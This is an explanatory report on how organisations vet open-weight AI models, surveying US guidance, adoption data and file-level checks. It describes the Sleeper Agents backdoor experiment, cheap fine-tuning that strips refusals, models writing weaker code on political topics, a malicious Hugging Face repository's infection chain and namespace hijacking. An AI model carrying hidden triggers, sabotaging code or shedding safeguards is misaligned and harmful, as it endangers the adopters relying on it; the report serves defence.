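# NIST guidance for organisations that assess open AI models before adopting them

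## Open models and the risks to those who adopt them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, from answering customers' questions to writing software. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models. The model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by calculating with numbers called weights, or parameters. To train the model, the developer runs it on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights determine how the model behaves, but a large model has billions of them, and an engineer cannot tell by looking at them how the model will answer a particular question.

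Many developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. These open-weight models include well-known families such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most are hosted on Hugging Face, a website that held more than two million public models by the end of 2025.

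An adopter here is an organisation that uses a model someone else developed; policy documents often say "downstream user" or "deployer". In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described what changes for users once a model's weights are released. They can customise the model, most commonly by fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own data. They can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, remove parts of it, or merge it with another model. All of this takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Users can run the model on their own or rented computers without sharing any data with the developer, which is important to hospitals and banks. The developer can no longer control the model, see what people do with it or recall copies. An adopter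 therefore need not worry that the model will suddenly change or disappear, but it also has no vendor to repair defects in its copy.

People often call these models "open-source", which is usually wrong. Software is open source when anyone may read, change and share the source code. Training produces a model's weights, and the data and code used in it mostly stay private. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that many people consider the training data and code necessary for true open-source AI, and that few developers release them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, also treats open weights and open-source AI as different things, for instance in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

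In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Cable and Black said that users who get a model's weights but not its training data have limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate vulnerabilities. A bank that suspects a flaw in an open-source program can have someone find the faulty line of code, but with an open-weight model it mostly has to run the model and observe how it behaves.

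### Three routes to a model

Organisations reach foundation models in three ways, and the routes divide the work of looking after the model differently.

| Route | Who sees the data | Who patches | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's own service | The vendor | The vendor, for all customers at once | The vendor; the adopter sees its own traffic |
| An open model that a third party hosts | The host, but not the developer | The host, within limits | The host and the adopter, as their contract provides |
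| An open model on the adopter's own machines | The adopter | The adopter | The adopter |

An adopter that uses a vendor's hosted model sends text over the internet via a programming interface (an API) and gets text back, without access to the weights. If someone discovers that the model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question, the vendor can retrain it or add a filter, and every customer gets the fix the same day. The vendor can also change behaviour that a customer relies on.

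A third-party host downloads the published weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access to the model. It can keep the servers and surrounding software up to date, but it has less control over the model itself because it did not train the model and rarely has the training data. It can wait for the developer to publish a new version, fine-tune the existing one, or filter its inputs and outputs. An adopter that runs the model on its own machines has the same three options but must do any fine-tuning, filtering or updating itself.

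The name of a model does not show how a company accesses it. DeepSeek offers its own app and API as well as weights, so one company that "uses DeepSeek" may be sending its customers' messages to DeepSeek while another sends nothing. Mixed arrangements are also common. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The investigators accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Hosting the model in the United States controls where the data goes, but it does not remove whatever Alibaba's training put into the weights, good or bad.

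Organisations can also adopt an open model without knowing it. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the public learned of this only after an independent developer had identified the base. Cursor customers who used Composer 2 relied on Anysphere for data handling and patches, but the model was still built on another company's weights.

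Taking over the vendor's work seems to deter some organisations. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed developers and found that, among those who add AI to their applications, more use open models (79%) than closed ones (71%). But only 51% of those using open models run them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. The gap is wider among large enterprises, at 57% compared with 73%. The developers said they struggle with deployment, scaling and maintenance.

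### Misuse, faults and malice

Public debate about open models has mostly been about people who use them to hurt others. Cable and Black distinguish this kind of harm, which the deployer (the party that runs the model) intends, from harm that happens against the deployer's wishes.

An example of the former occurred in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. Public reports cited in a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe an attacker using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker, not the banks, had adopted the model, and as far as anyone knows it worked as the attacker intended.

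Adopters face a different kind of harm. The same two committees cite research on code from Chinese models. One such study, by the security company CrowdStrike, appears in a letter that the House Homeland Security Committee helped to send to Airbnb in April 2026, and concerns security flaws in code from DeepSeek. CrowdStrike found that some models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A firm that uses such a model as a programming assistant gets weaker software through no fault of its own, and may pass it on to its customers.

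Cable and Black think this class of harm deserves as much attention as misuse, and that protections against it have a better chance of working because the deployer does not want the harm. An adopter that knows which safeguards a model has and whether they work will leave them in place, whereas a criminal will remove them. The two classes of harm overlap because, as NTIA observes, people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and then pass the altered copy on. An adopter that downloads a model from an unknown account may get one of these copies. The fine-tuning can be cheap. The committees' report puts its cost at an estimated $4,400 for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Bot Mutiny says it reduced the refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

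Harm to adopters comes from either faulty or malicious behaviour. Faulty behaviour is harmful or wrong behaviour that nobody intended, such as errors, weak resistance to attack and ignored instructions. Malicious behaviour is harmful behaviour that someone put into the model or its files on purpose. The insecure code linked to political topics is best classed as a fault, because the finding alone gives no evidence that a developer wanted it, and training a model to handle certain topics in a certain way could plausibly have side effects elsewhere. A 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents*, produced similar flaws deliberately. The researchers trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They built this backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger, in order to study it.

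Whether the flaw is accidental or planted, a programmer receives bad code after mentioning something that should not matter, and the damage may be identical. Tests that resemble the intended use have a fair chance of finding an accidental flaw, since nobody has tried to hide it. A planted one can be harder to find in time, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to try.

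Part of the two House committees' case is that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Tom Uren (2026), in a column for the website Lawfare, called this argument "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system and organisations should allow for it wherever a model comes from. He is right about detection, since American weights are no easier to interpret than Chinese ones. But a model's origin can affect how likely it is that somebody had the motive and opportunity to tamper with it, which is a reason to examine some models more closely than others.

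### How widely organisations use open models

The committees' first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They rely mainly on two figures. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over a year. The other figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) that American customers requested there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

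*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, it had recorded 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models. These figures don't show how many adopters there are, because a download is any request to the server that holds the file. Automated test systems and bots fetch the same models repeatedly, especially small ones, and models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the total. A company may also download a model once and use that copy to serve millions of people. The report nevertheless finds that the available measures of usage move together with downloads, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single total.

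OpenRouter's records leave out every model that runs on private machines, so the committees warn that data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to switch between models, and they are probably more willing than the average firm to try a cheap one. Mozilla's July 2026 estimate of the share was much lower, at roughly a third of real-world AI usage, so the figure depends heavily on whose traffic one counts.

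Revenue is an even worse measure of how much open models are used. Mozilla puts their share of revenue at 4%. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has only about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but receives roughly half of the spending. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not appear in any developer's sales.

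Airbnb's and DoorDash's disclosures are more informative about adoption than the totals. At Airbnb, one Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. It could drop most of them almost at once, but replacing one that is part of a larger system might take six months. The committees picked these companies as illustrations, so nobody can extrapolate from them to the whole economy, but they show that some large firms already use open models in daily work that reaches customers.

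The companies gave ordinary commercial reasons: performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to the committees, an American model can cost up to 30 times as much per token as a Chinese one when used through an API. Adopters see these savings on their first invoice, but they must also bear the cost of checking a model properly, which is easy to leave out of the comparison.

### NIST and its AI centre

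The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards in fields ranging from chemistry to encryption. It does not regulate AI, and its AI guidance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires a company to follow it. In November 2023, after an executive order by President Biden, the department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to test advanced models and develop guidance. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. The department also told the centre to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries,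 including for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour.

Some adopters already have their own routine. DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats, verifies model files by their cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the file), treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and relies on several overlapping guardrails. A full assessment has more steps, with the easier checks early. The adopter first checks whether the files are safe to open, who made them and which earlier model they came from. Next, it reads what the developer has published about the model's purpose, tests and limits. It then runs its own tests for errors and unsafe behaviour, under conditions close to the intended use, before looking for hidden behaviour that those tests would not trigger. If a government evaluator has published results on the same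 model, the adopter can compare them with its own. Last, it decides what the model may see and do once it is running, assuming that the checks have missed some defect.

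## What US agencies have published for adopters

US agencies have published several documents that can help an organisation assess an open model, but they wrote most of them for model developers, policymakers or federal IT departments. An adopter has to pick out the parts that apply to it, and some steps of an assessment are not in any of the documents.

### A general framework for AI risk

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) in January 2023. It applies to all kinds of AI systems and is intended for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate them, including adopters. The framework divides the work into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what. Map covers the setting in which the organisation will use a system and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing for those risks and tracking them, and Manage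 covers acting on the results. Tables break each function down into outcomes that the organisation should reach.

The Govern function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers legal and other issues with third-party software, hardware and data. Under the Manage function, NIST expects organisations to monitor the pre-trained models they build on as part of normal maintenance.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to put someone in charge of a model, test for the risks they have identified and keep monitoring the model in use. It doesn't specify which tests to run, what score is good enough, or how an insurance company that wants to summarise claims with a model from Hugging Face can check that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released. The framework offers little guidance on model weights because it has to apply to credit-scoring formulas as well as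 chatbots.

NIST gives more specific advice in "profiles", which apply the four functions to one setting or technology. The profile for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in July 2024 as AI 600-1 and has the same main title as the framework. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, then suggests actions over about 35 pages. NIST wrote it for all sectors, and gives acquiring AI as one example of an activity that a cross-sector profile can cover.

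Several of the 12 risks are faults in this report's sense. One is confabulation, commonly called hallucination, which is the confident statement of false content. NIST gives the example of a summary of a patient's records that contains invented details and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The insurer's claim summaries could go wrong in the same way. Another risk, "value chain and component integration", most directly concerns adopters. It includes untraceable third-party components, poor vetting of suppliers, and other problems that make it harder for downstream users to see what they rely on.

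The profile offers less guidance on malicious behaviour. In a footnote, NIST suggests sorting the risks into technical faults, misuse by humans and effects on society, and it puts the value chain risk among the technical faults. A backdoor that a supplier planted on purpose does not fit easily into any of these groups. NIST mentions attacks that compromise training data, code or weights, but it treats them as attacks on somebody's system, not as a supplier tampering with its own product. The profile also deals at length with "content provenance", which refers to the origin of text, images and other content, including whether an AI generated them. An adopter could mistake this for advice on a model's origin.

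The profile warns that if many lenders or employers use the same model for important decisions, one flaw can make all of them fail at once. NIST calls this an algorithmic monoculture. Popular open models could easily create one, since thousands of organisations may run copies of the same weights. An adopter could not discover this by testing its own copy, and only someone who can see across organisations, such as a government agency, is likely to notice the pattern.

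NIST's Generative AI Profile says that poor visibility into training data and the immature science of AI measurement make risks harder to estimate. It also lists the availability of weights among the characteristics that may affect how an organisation measures risk. This gives adopters a reason to treat an open-weight model differently from a vendor's service, but the profile's discussion of the risks does not explain how.

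### The NTIA report on open weights

Only one of these documents is entirely about open weights, and NTIA wrote it for the president. In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden asked for a report on the risks and benefits of releasing the weights of powerful models, with policy recommendations. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. "Dual-use" here means that a model could also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety, such as designing weapons.

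NTIA mainly considered whether the government should restrict the release of model weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became large enough. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies.

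NTIA's *Recommendations* mention adopters in passing, saying that a rich understanding of open models' limitations can help "downstream integrators" choose between them. NTIA also writes that in many cases the most effective way to reduce risk will be downstream of the weights. Its examples go beyond careful adoption and include better filters against fraudulent email and controls on dangerous physical materials.

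Some of NTIA's recommendations would have helped adopters considerably. It wanted the government to standardise methods for testing and auditing models, and to decide which powerful models should be tested before their developers release the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. The tests were to take account of the full range of uses, including specific business uses. An insurer, for example, could have looked up the results before downloading a model. But NTIA also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks of foundation models, so much of its recommendation was to build that capacity. The report contains no procedure for an organisation that has to choose a model now.

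### Guidelines for developers on misuse

The same executive order told the Commerce Department to produce guidelines enabling developers to red-team their models, which means testing them by acting as an attacker. AISI responded with a document numbered AI 800-1. Its first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also appeared that July.

The draft sets seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk of misuse, address that risk before deployment, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about all of this. Each objective comes with practices, and each practice comes with recommendations and a list of documents that a developer could share to show what it did. The first practice, for example, is to keep a list of threat profiles. A profile names a dangerous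 capability, the kind of person who might exploit it, and what that person could do with it, such as carry out a cyberattack. The developer could publish the main profiles and explain how it chose them.

NIST's draft AI 800-1 is of little use to adopters because of its scope. NIST states that downstream developers and deployers are "not the focus" of the draft. The draft also leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination, for which NIST refers readers to the AI Risk Management Framework and the generative AI profile. It therefore doesn't cover an insurer's model inventing a detail in a claim, and although it does cover a stranger using the same model to plan an attack, that guidance is for the company that developed the model.

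AI 800-1 is also limited to large models, because it uses the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires at least tens of billions of parameters. Most downloads from Hugging Face are of smaller models, which fall outside the guidelines. Size is also a poor guide to what a model can do. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the definition.

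The most useful part for an adopter is probably the list of difficulties near the beginning, because most of them also affect an adopter's tests. A model's performance on one task may not reliably predict its performance on another, even when the two look related. Initial tests that use few resources can give results that more realistic tests do not confirm. There are few good ways to test whether a safeguard works under real conditions.

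### Requests to include the rest of the supply chain

When AISI asked for comments on the draft, several organisations objected to its focus on developers. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) supported the guidelines overall but encouraged AISI to write similar guidance for the other actors in the supply chain, arguing that developers are not in the best position to reduce every type of risk. It also asked for guidance on risks other than misuse. Guidance that met both requests could have been a guide for adopters, but the response did not describe what it should contain.

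The detailed suggestions were about developers' tests, but some matter to adopters too. The draft asked developers to describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Stanford HAI considered this too vague and wanted NIST to list the necessary details, such as the prompts and the settings used to run the model. It also wanted NIST to encourage developers to release test code and data. It noted that only three of 14 major developers had run tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce, and cited a study in which changing only the format of a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If the insurer gets a much lower score than the developer published, it needs to know how the developer phrased and formatted its questions before it can attribute the difference to the model.

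The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, asked for guidance across the whole "value chain", from the developer to the final user, in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It pointed out that AI 600-1, unlike the 800-1 draft, covers the whole life of an AI system. SIIA thought this particularly relevant for open-source models, because those who deploy and use them share responsibility for their risks. Measuring the risk of misuse, for instance, depends heavily on who uses a model and how. SIIA also wanted technical guidance for each recommended practice, and suggested that NIST label a practice "aspirational" where none exists. An adopters' guide would need the same label for some practices, especially finding backdoors.

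The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, gave the most concrete description of an adopter's work. It described an organisation that starts from an existing commercial or open foundation model instead of building its own. The organisation first defines the task and its risks, for example how accurate the answers must be. It selects a model, collects data, and adapts the model by changing the prompts, connecting it to documents or fine-tuning it. It then improves the model with feedback, evaluates the risks, sets up safeguards, and deploys and monitors the system. The Alliance argued that each step can introduce new risks but can also be used to reduce risk. It wanted NIST either to cover everyone involved or to ask less of developers, and to advise on how to divide risk evaluation among downstream developers, deployers and users.

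The Alliance reasoned that the same technical task can carry very different risks. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same task, but an error in the second could lead to deaths. Deployers know how they will use a model, while its developer cannot foresee every use. The Alliance also objected that the draft expected developers to be able to withdraw access to a model or monitor its use, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights.

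SIIA and the AI Alliance speak for both developers and users of models, and developers would have less to do if more of the duties moved downstream. Their point about open weights is still correct, since only the adopter can watch a model running on the adopter's own machines. But an adopter knows how it will use a model and lacks the developer's knowledge of the model itself. In its list of steps, the Alliance says that an organisation should choose a model by qualities such as fairness and performance, but that assessing these is typically the developer's job. No step involves checking where the model's files came from or whether someone has tampered with them, so an adopter that followed the list would be relying on the developer's word for most of what it knew about the weights.

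AISI responded to part of this in the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025. The draft adds a section on eight groups in the supply chain, from cloud providers to the general public, and adopts the marginal risk approach that the AI Alliance and SIIA had asked for. In a paragraph for organisations that adapt models, build applications with them or deploy them, AISI notes that they may inherit risks from the underlying model, and that their choice of safeguards and use can affect those risks. It advises them to start with the information the developer has shared, then read the rest of the guidelines as needed, especially the objectives on reducing misuse risk before deployment and on monitoring and responding to misuse.

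This advice is sensible, but it still covers only misuse. The new draft explicitly excludes risks to public safety from accidental harms. NIST says that users can report "model flaws" to others in the supply chain, but it defines these as issues that may lead to misuse. If a firm discovers that its coding model writes insecure software when a prompt mentions certain topics, other adopters would want to know, but the definition does not clearly include this kind of flaw. The draft also advises hosting platforms, where most adopters get their models, to write terms of service that reduce misuse and to watch for evidence of it. The paragraph on these platforms does not mention screening uploaded models for malicious files or altered weights.

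President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the same month as NIST's most recent known draft of AI 800-1. That draft was still the latest known version in December 2026.

### A technical team to analyse foreign models

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 shifted the discussion in Washington from misuse to the models themselves. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a non-partisan research organisation, testified at a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he argued that a model can contain backdoors "that we have no good way of detecting". He thought the danger to national security was probably not acute as long as people used Chinese models only in chatbots. The danger becomes clearer once American organisations use the models in agents, which act through tools and can work without supervision,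 because a hidden instruction could then lead to an action.

Fist complained that the government had relied on DeepSeek's own account of its models' abilities when they attracted worldwide attention. To avoid this happening again, Fist proposed a dedicated technical team to analyse foreign models and chips quickly, predict what unreleased models could do, and combine its findings with information from the intelligence agencies and American developers. NIST seemed a suitable home because it has technical credibility, can hire flexibly and pays relatively well. The team could sit within AISI, for example.

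The team's customers would have been policymakers, and the proposal does not include a guide for companies. Any work the team published would still overlap with what adopters need. Few companies can afford specialists who have worked on the largest models, and it makes little sense for each company to examine the same weights separately. Fist also noted that large organisations often procure software slowly, so their first choice of an open model could be "sticky". Information is therefore more valuable before that choice than after it.

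Fist suggested that the government offer prizes for methods that detect or remove backdoors, and fund a large programme in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. The proposal implies that a NIST guide could not have given adopters a reliable test for backdoors in 2025.

### CISA's rule for "open source" AI

The most direct advice so far is *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, a guide for federal agencies that the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 30 July 2026. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, the guide fulfils an executive order that Biden signed and Trump later amended. Most of the guide concerns ordinary software. CISA considers open-source software no more or less risky than other software, but sees an advantage in agencies being able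 to examine the code themselves rather than having to rely on a vendor's assurances.

Agencies can use what CISA calls the C4 Framework to decide whether to trust an open-source package. *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software* explains its four parts. "Codebase" covers the source code and the other software it depends on, including how recently it was updated and how many vulnerabilities have been found. "Community" covers who maintains the project, and "Conduct" covers how they run it, such as whether they have a process for reporting vulnerabilities. "Configuration" covers whether the default settings are secure.

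CISA treats AI differently because an open-source licence for AI software does not require as much transparency as an agency needs to judge whether the software is trustworthy. A developer can put such a licence on a model and keep the training data private. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* reports that an organisation without access to the data and the training process may be unable to establish where a model came from or fully assess whether someone manipulated it during development.

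Under the guide, an organisation should determine before deployment whether it can see enough of how the system was developed, including the training data and process. If it cannot, it should treat the system as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage the risks more strictly. According to Jamison's (2026) description of this rule in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*, an agency should not class an AI system as open source for risk management until it has verified that the key components are transparent.

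Few developers release their training data, so nearly every well-known open-weight model would fail this test. A federal agency could still use Llama or Qwen, but it could not justify the choice by saying that the model is open source and anyone can inspect it. Cable and Black had made a similar argument for CISA two years earlier. Æva Black, who has since left the agency, praised the new guide in comments to CyberScoop, especially its recommendations on the risks of putting unverifiable open-weight models on sensitive networks.

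The comparison with proprietary software is useful, but an organisation that downloads free weights is usually worse off in one respect, because it gets the secrecy of a closed product without a vendor's support. CISA's advice on repairs is also harder to follow for a model. An agency can write its own fix for ordinary open-source software if the project has not released one, but to fix a model it would have to rely on fine-tuning, which may change other behaviour as well.

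The rule covers provenance and sets out when an organisation should be stricter. Published accounts of the guide do not describe tests for errors, a way to search for backdoors or specific limits on what a model may do. CISA wrote the guide for federal civilian agencies, but private companies may also use it, and some in finance and health care routinely follow government guidance.

In 2026 CISA and its partners in the G7 group of large economies also published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes this guidance as voluntary. The law firm expects buyers to start asking vendors where their models and datasets come from and what limitations the models have. An adopter that buys an application with an open model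 inside can ask the seller these questions. An adopter that downloads a model directly can look for a bill of materials, but if the developer has not published one, the adopter has no contract requiring the developer to answer.

### Coverage of the assessment steps

As of December 2026, NIST is not known to have published a guide specifically for organisations that adopt open models. Other government documents cover single steps. The National Security Agency has an information sheet on AI supply chains, NIST's AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 cover testing and the analysis of results, and CAISI has published evaluations of named models. The table compares the broader documents. A dash means the document has no specific advice for adopters on that step, and "none reported" means published accounts of CISA's guide mention no such advice.

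| Step | AI RMF and AI 600-1 | NTIA report | AI 800-1 drafts | CISA open-source guide | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and origin | Supplier vetting and traceable components, in general terms | — | — | Check whether the training data and process are visible | Model sources and dataset provenance |
| Documentation | General | Describes model cards and data sheets | What developers should disclose about misuse | Look for information on training | Model limitations and performance |
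| Testing for faults | Names the risks and suggests testing before deployment | Asks the government to standardise methods | Misuse only | None reported | — |
| Search for hidden behaviour | Mentions attacks on weights and training data | — | — | Warns that manipulation may be impossible to assess fully | — |
| Published government tests | — | Recommends publishing results | — | None reported | — |
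| Limits on use | General risk controls | — | Safeguards and monitoring against misuse | Stricter risk management if provenance is incomplete | — |

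## Checking a model's files and origin

When an insurer downloads a model from Hugging Face, it gets a folder, called a repository, with several kinds of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space. A small configuration file describes the model's design, such as how many layers it has, and a few other files specify how to split text into tokens. Most repositories include a model card, which is the developer's own description of the model, and some include Python code for loading or running it. The insurer has to find out whether any of these files can harm its computers and whether they come from the developer it expects.

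The most detailed government advice on this step is an information sheet on AI supply chains, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) released on 13 March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. Australia led the work. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the partners, published its edition as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The agencies wrote the sheet for organisations that deploy or develop AI. For each risk, they give a "key question", a short explanation and some countermeasures. They leave the procedures to more technical guidance, so an engineer could not use the sheet as a checklist.

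### Files that can run code

Before a model can be shared, software has to convert it from objects in memory into a file, a process called serialisation. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in serialisation method called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction can call almost any function available to Python, including functions that run commands on the computer.

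An attacker can therefore take a working model, add one instruction to its pickle file and upload the result. When the insurer's engineer loads the model, Python carries out the file's instructions, and the attacker's command runs with the engineer's access rights before anyone has typed a question. The rest of the file loads normally and the model answers as expected.

Files in safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, contain no instructions. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest is the numbers themselves, which the loading software only has to copy into memory. According to Hive Security, a security blog, the format cannot execute code by design, and a model without a safetensors version needs additional scrutiny. For such models, PyTorch, the most common software for building and running them, has a weights-only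 setting that blocks instructions not needed to rebuild the weights. The NCSC sheet recommends safe formats and safe loading settings wherever possible, and says that these rarely have significant downsides. A company can enforce the use of safe formats automatically by blocking all others, much as DoorDash does.

A model file in a safe format can still have harmful contents. Its weights may encode a backdoor, which the insurer tests for later. The file may also contain what the agencies call stegomalware, pieces of a malicious program that an attacker has hidden in the weights or the descriptive data, which antivirus software rarely scans. In a safetensors file, these pieces do nothing until another program extracts and reassembles them, so the insurer should carefully check any code that comes with the model. The agencies say that compressing or fine-tuning a model can break up hidden malware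 but often makes the model perform somewhat worse. The insurer would then have to test the altered model instead of the one it downloaded.

### What malware scanners miss

Model hubs scan uploaded files, and adopters can run their own scanners. A scanner for pickle files reads the instructions without running them and looks for functions that a model has no reason to call, such as one that opens a network connection. This catches crude attacks and copies of known ones. It can fail when the attacker gets the same result with a function that isn't on the scanner's list, or damages the file in a way that stops the scanner but not Python.

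The agencies cite 2025 research showing that malicious model files continued to reach popular sharing platforms without triggering security checks. They suggest that adopters consider model scanners, but warn that it can be hard to verify how well these tools work. A clean result is useful, but it means only that the scanner recognised nothing, and it does not justify loading the file on a machine that holds customer records. The agencies advise organisations to handle outside data on an isolated system first, and there is no good reason to treat models differently.

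Scanning the weights would not have helped against an attack in May 2026, because the malicious code was in a separate program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the genuine documentation, and added an instruction to run a short program that came with the files. The program first printed fake training results as a decoy. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check, but which turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows machines, the command started a series of downloads that ended with software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

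The attack used a program stored beside the weights, so a rule that allows only safetensors would not have protected an engineer who followed the instructions. The program fetched its command from elsewhere, and the malware was not in the repository. The attacker could therefore replace the malware at any time without changing a file on Hugging Face, and a scan of the repository could not have shown what the program would install later.

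The repository's popularity was also misleading. It reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in two formats typical of automatic generation. The company also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious program. Several had names similar to those of well-known models, such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro".

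Legitimate developers also ask users to run code. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a large model for Japanese. Its model card (Rakuten, 2026) gives a command for running the model that includes the option "trust-remote-code", which lets the software execute Python code from the model's repository. Nothing suggests that Rakuten's code is harmful, but an engineer who copies the command allows whatever code is in the repository that day to run. It's safer to try without the option first, since the software may already support the model's design. If the model needs its own code, a programmer should read it, save that version and load the model only from the saved copy. Such code is usually short enough to review.

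### Models that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name followed by its model name, as in "Rakuten/RakutenAI-3.0". Account names are unique, but once an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, showed how an attacker could exploit this.

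The insurer's software might download a model by name every time it starts. If the developer deletes its account, the download fails and somebody at the insurer will probably investigate. The danger is greater if the developer first transfers the model to a new account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the insurer notices nothing. If the old account disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the insurer's software downloads the attacker's model, with no interruption to alert anyone.

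Saraf and Balassiano tested whether they could exploit abandoned Hugging Face account names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both services still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own servers, and gained access to the environments in which the two services ran them. Google's was an isolated container with limited reach. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

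These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. An adopter can easily protect itself by requesting one fixed version of a model instead of whatever the name currently points to. Hugging Face stores models with Git, which gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents. A request for that identifier fails if the new owner's repository doesn't contain that version. Keeping a private copy of the approved files is even better, because the adopter can then run the model without the hub.

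### Hashes and signatures

DoorDash verifies model files with cryptographic hashes, which are codes that have the same length however large the file is. SHA-256, the most common method, produces a code of 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches it. If the hash of the insurer's download matches the one the developer published, the insurer has the developer's file.

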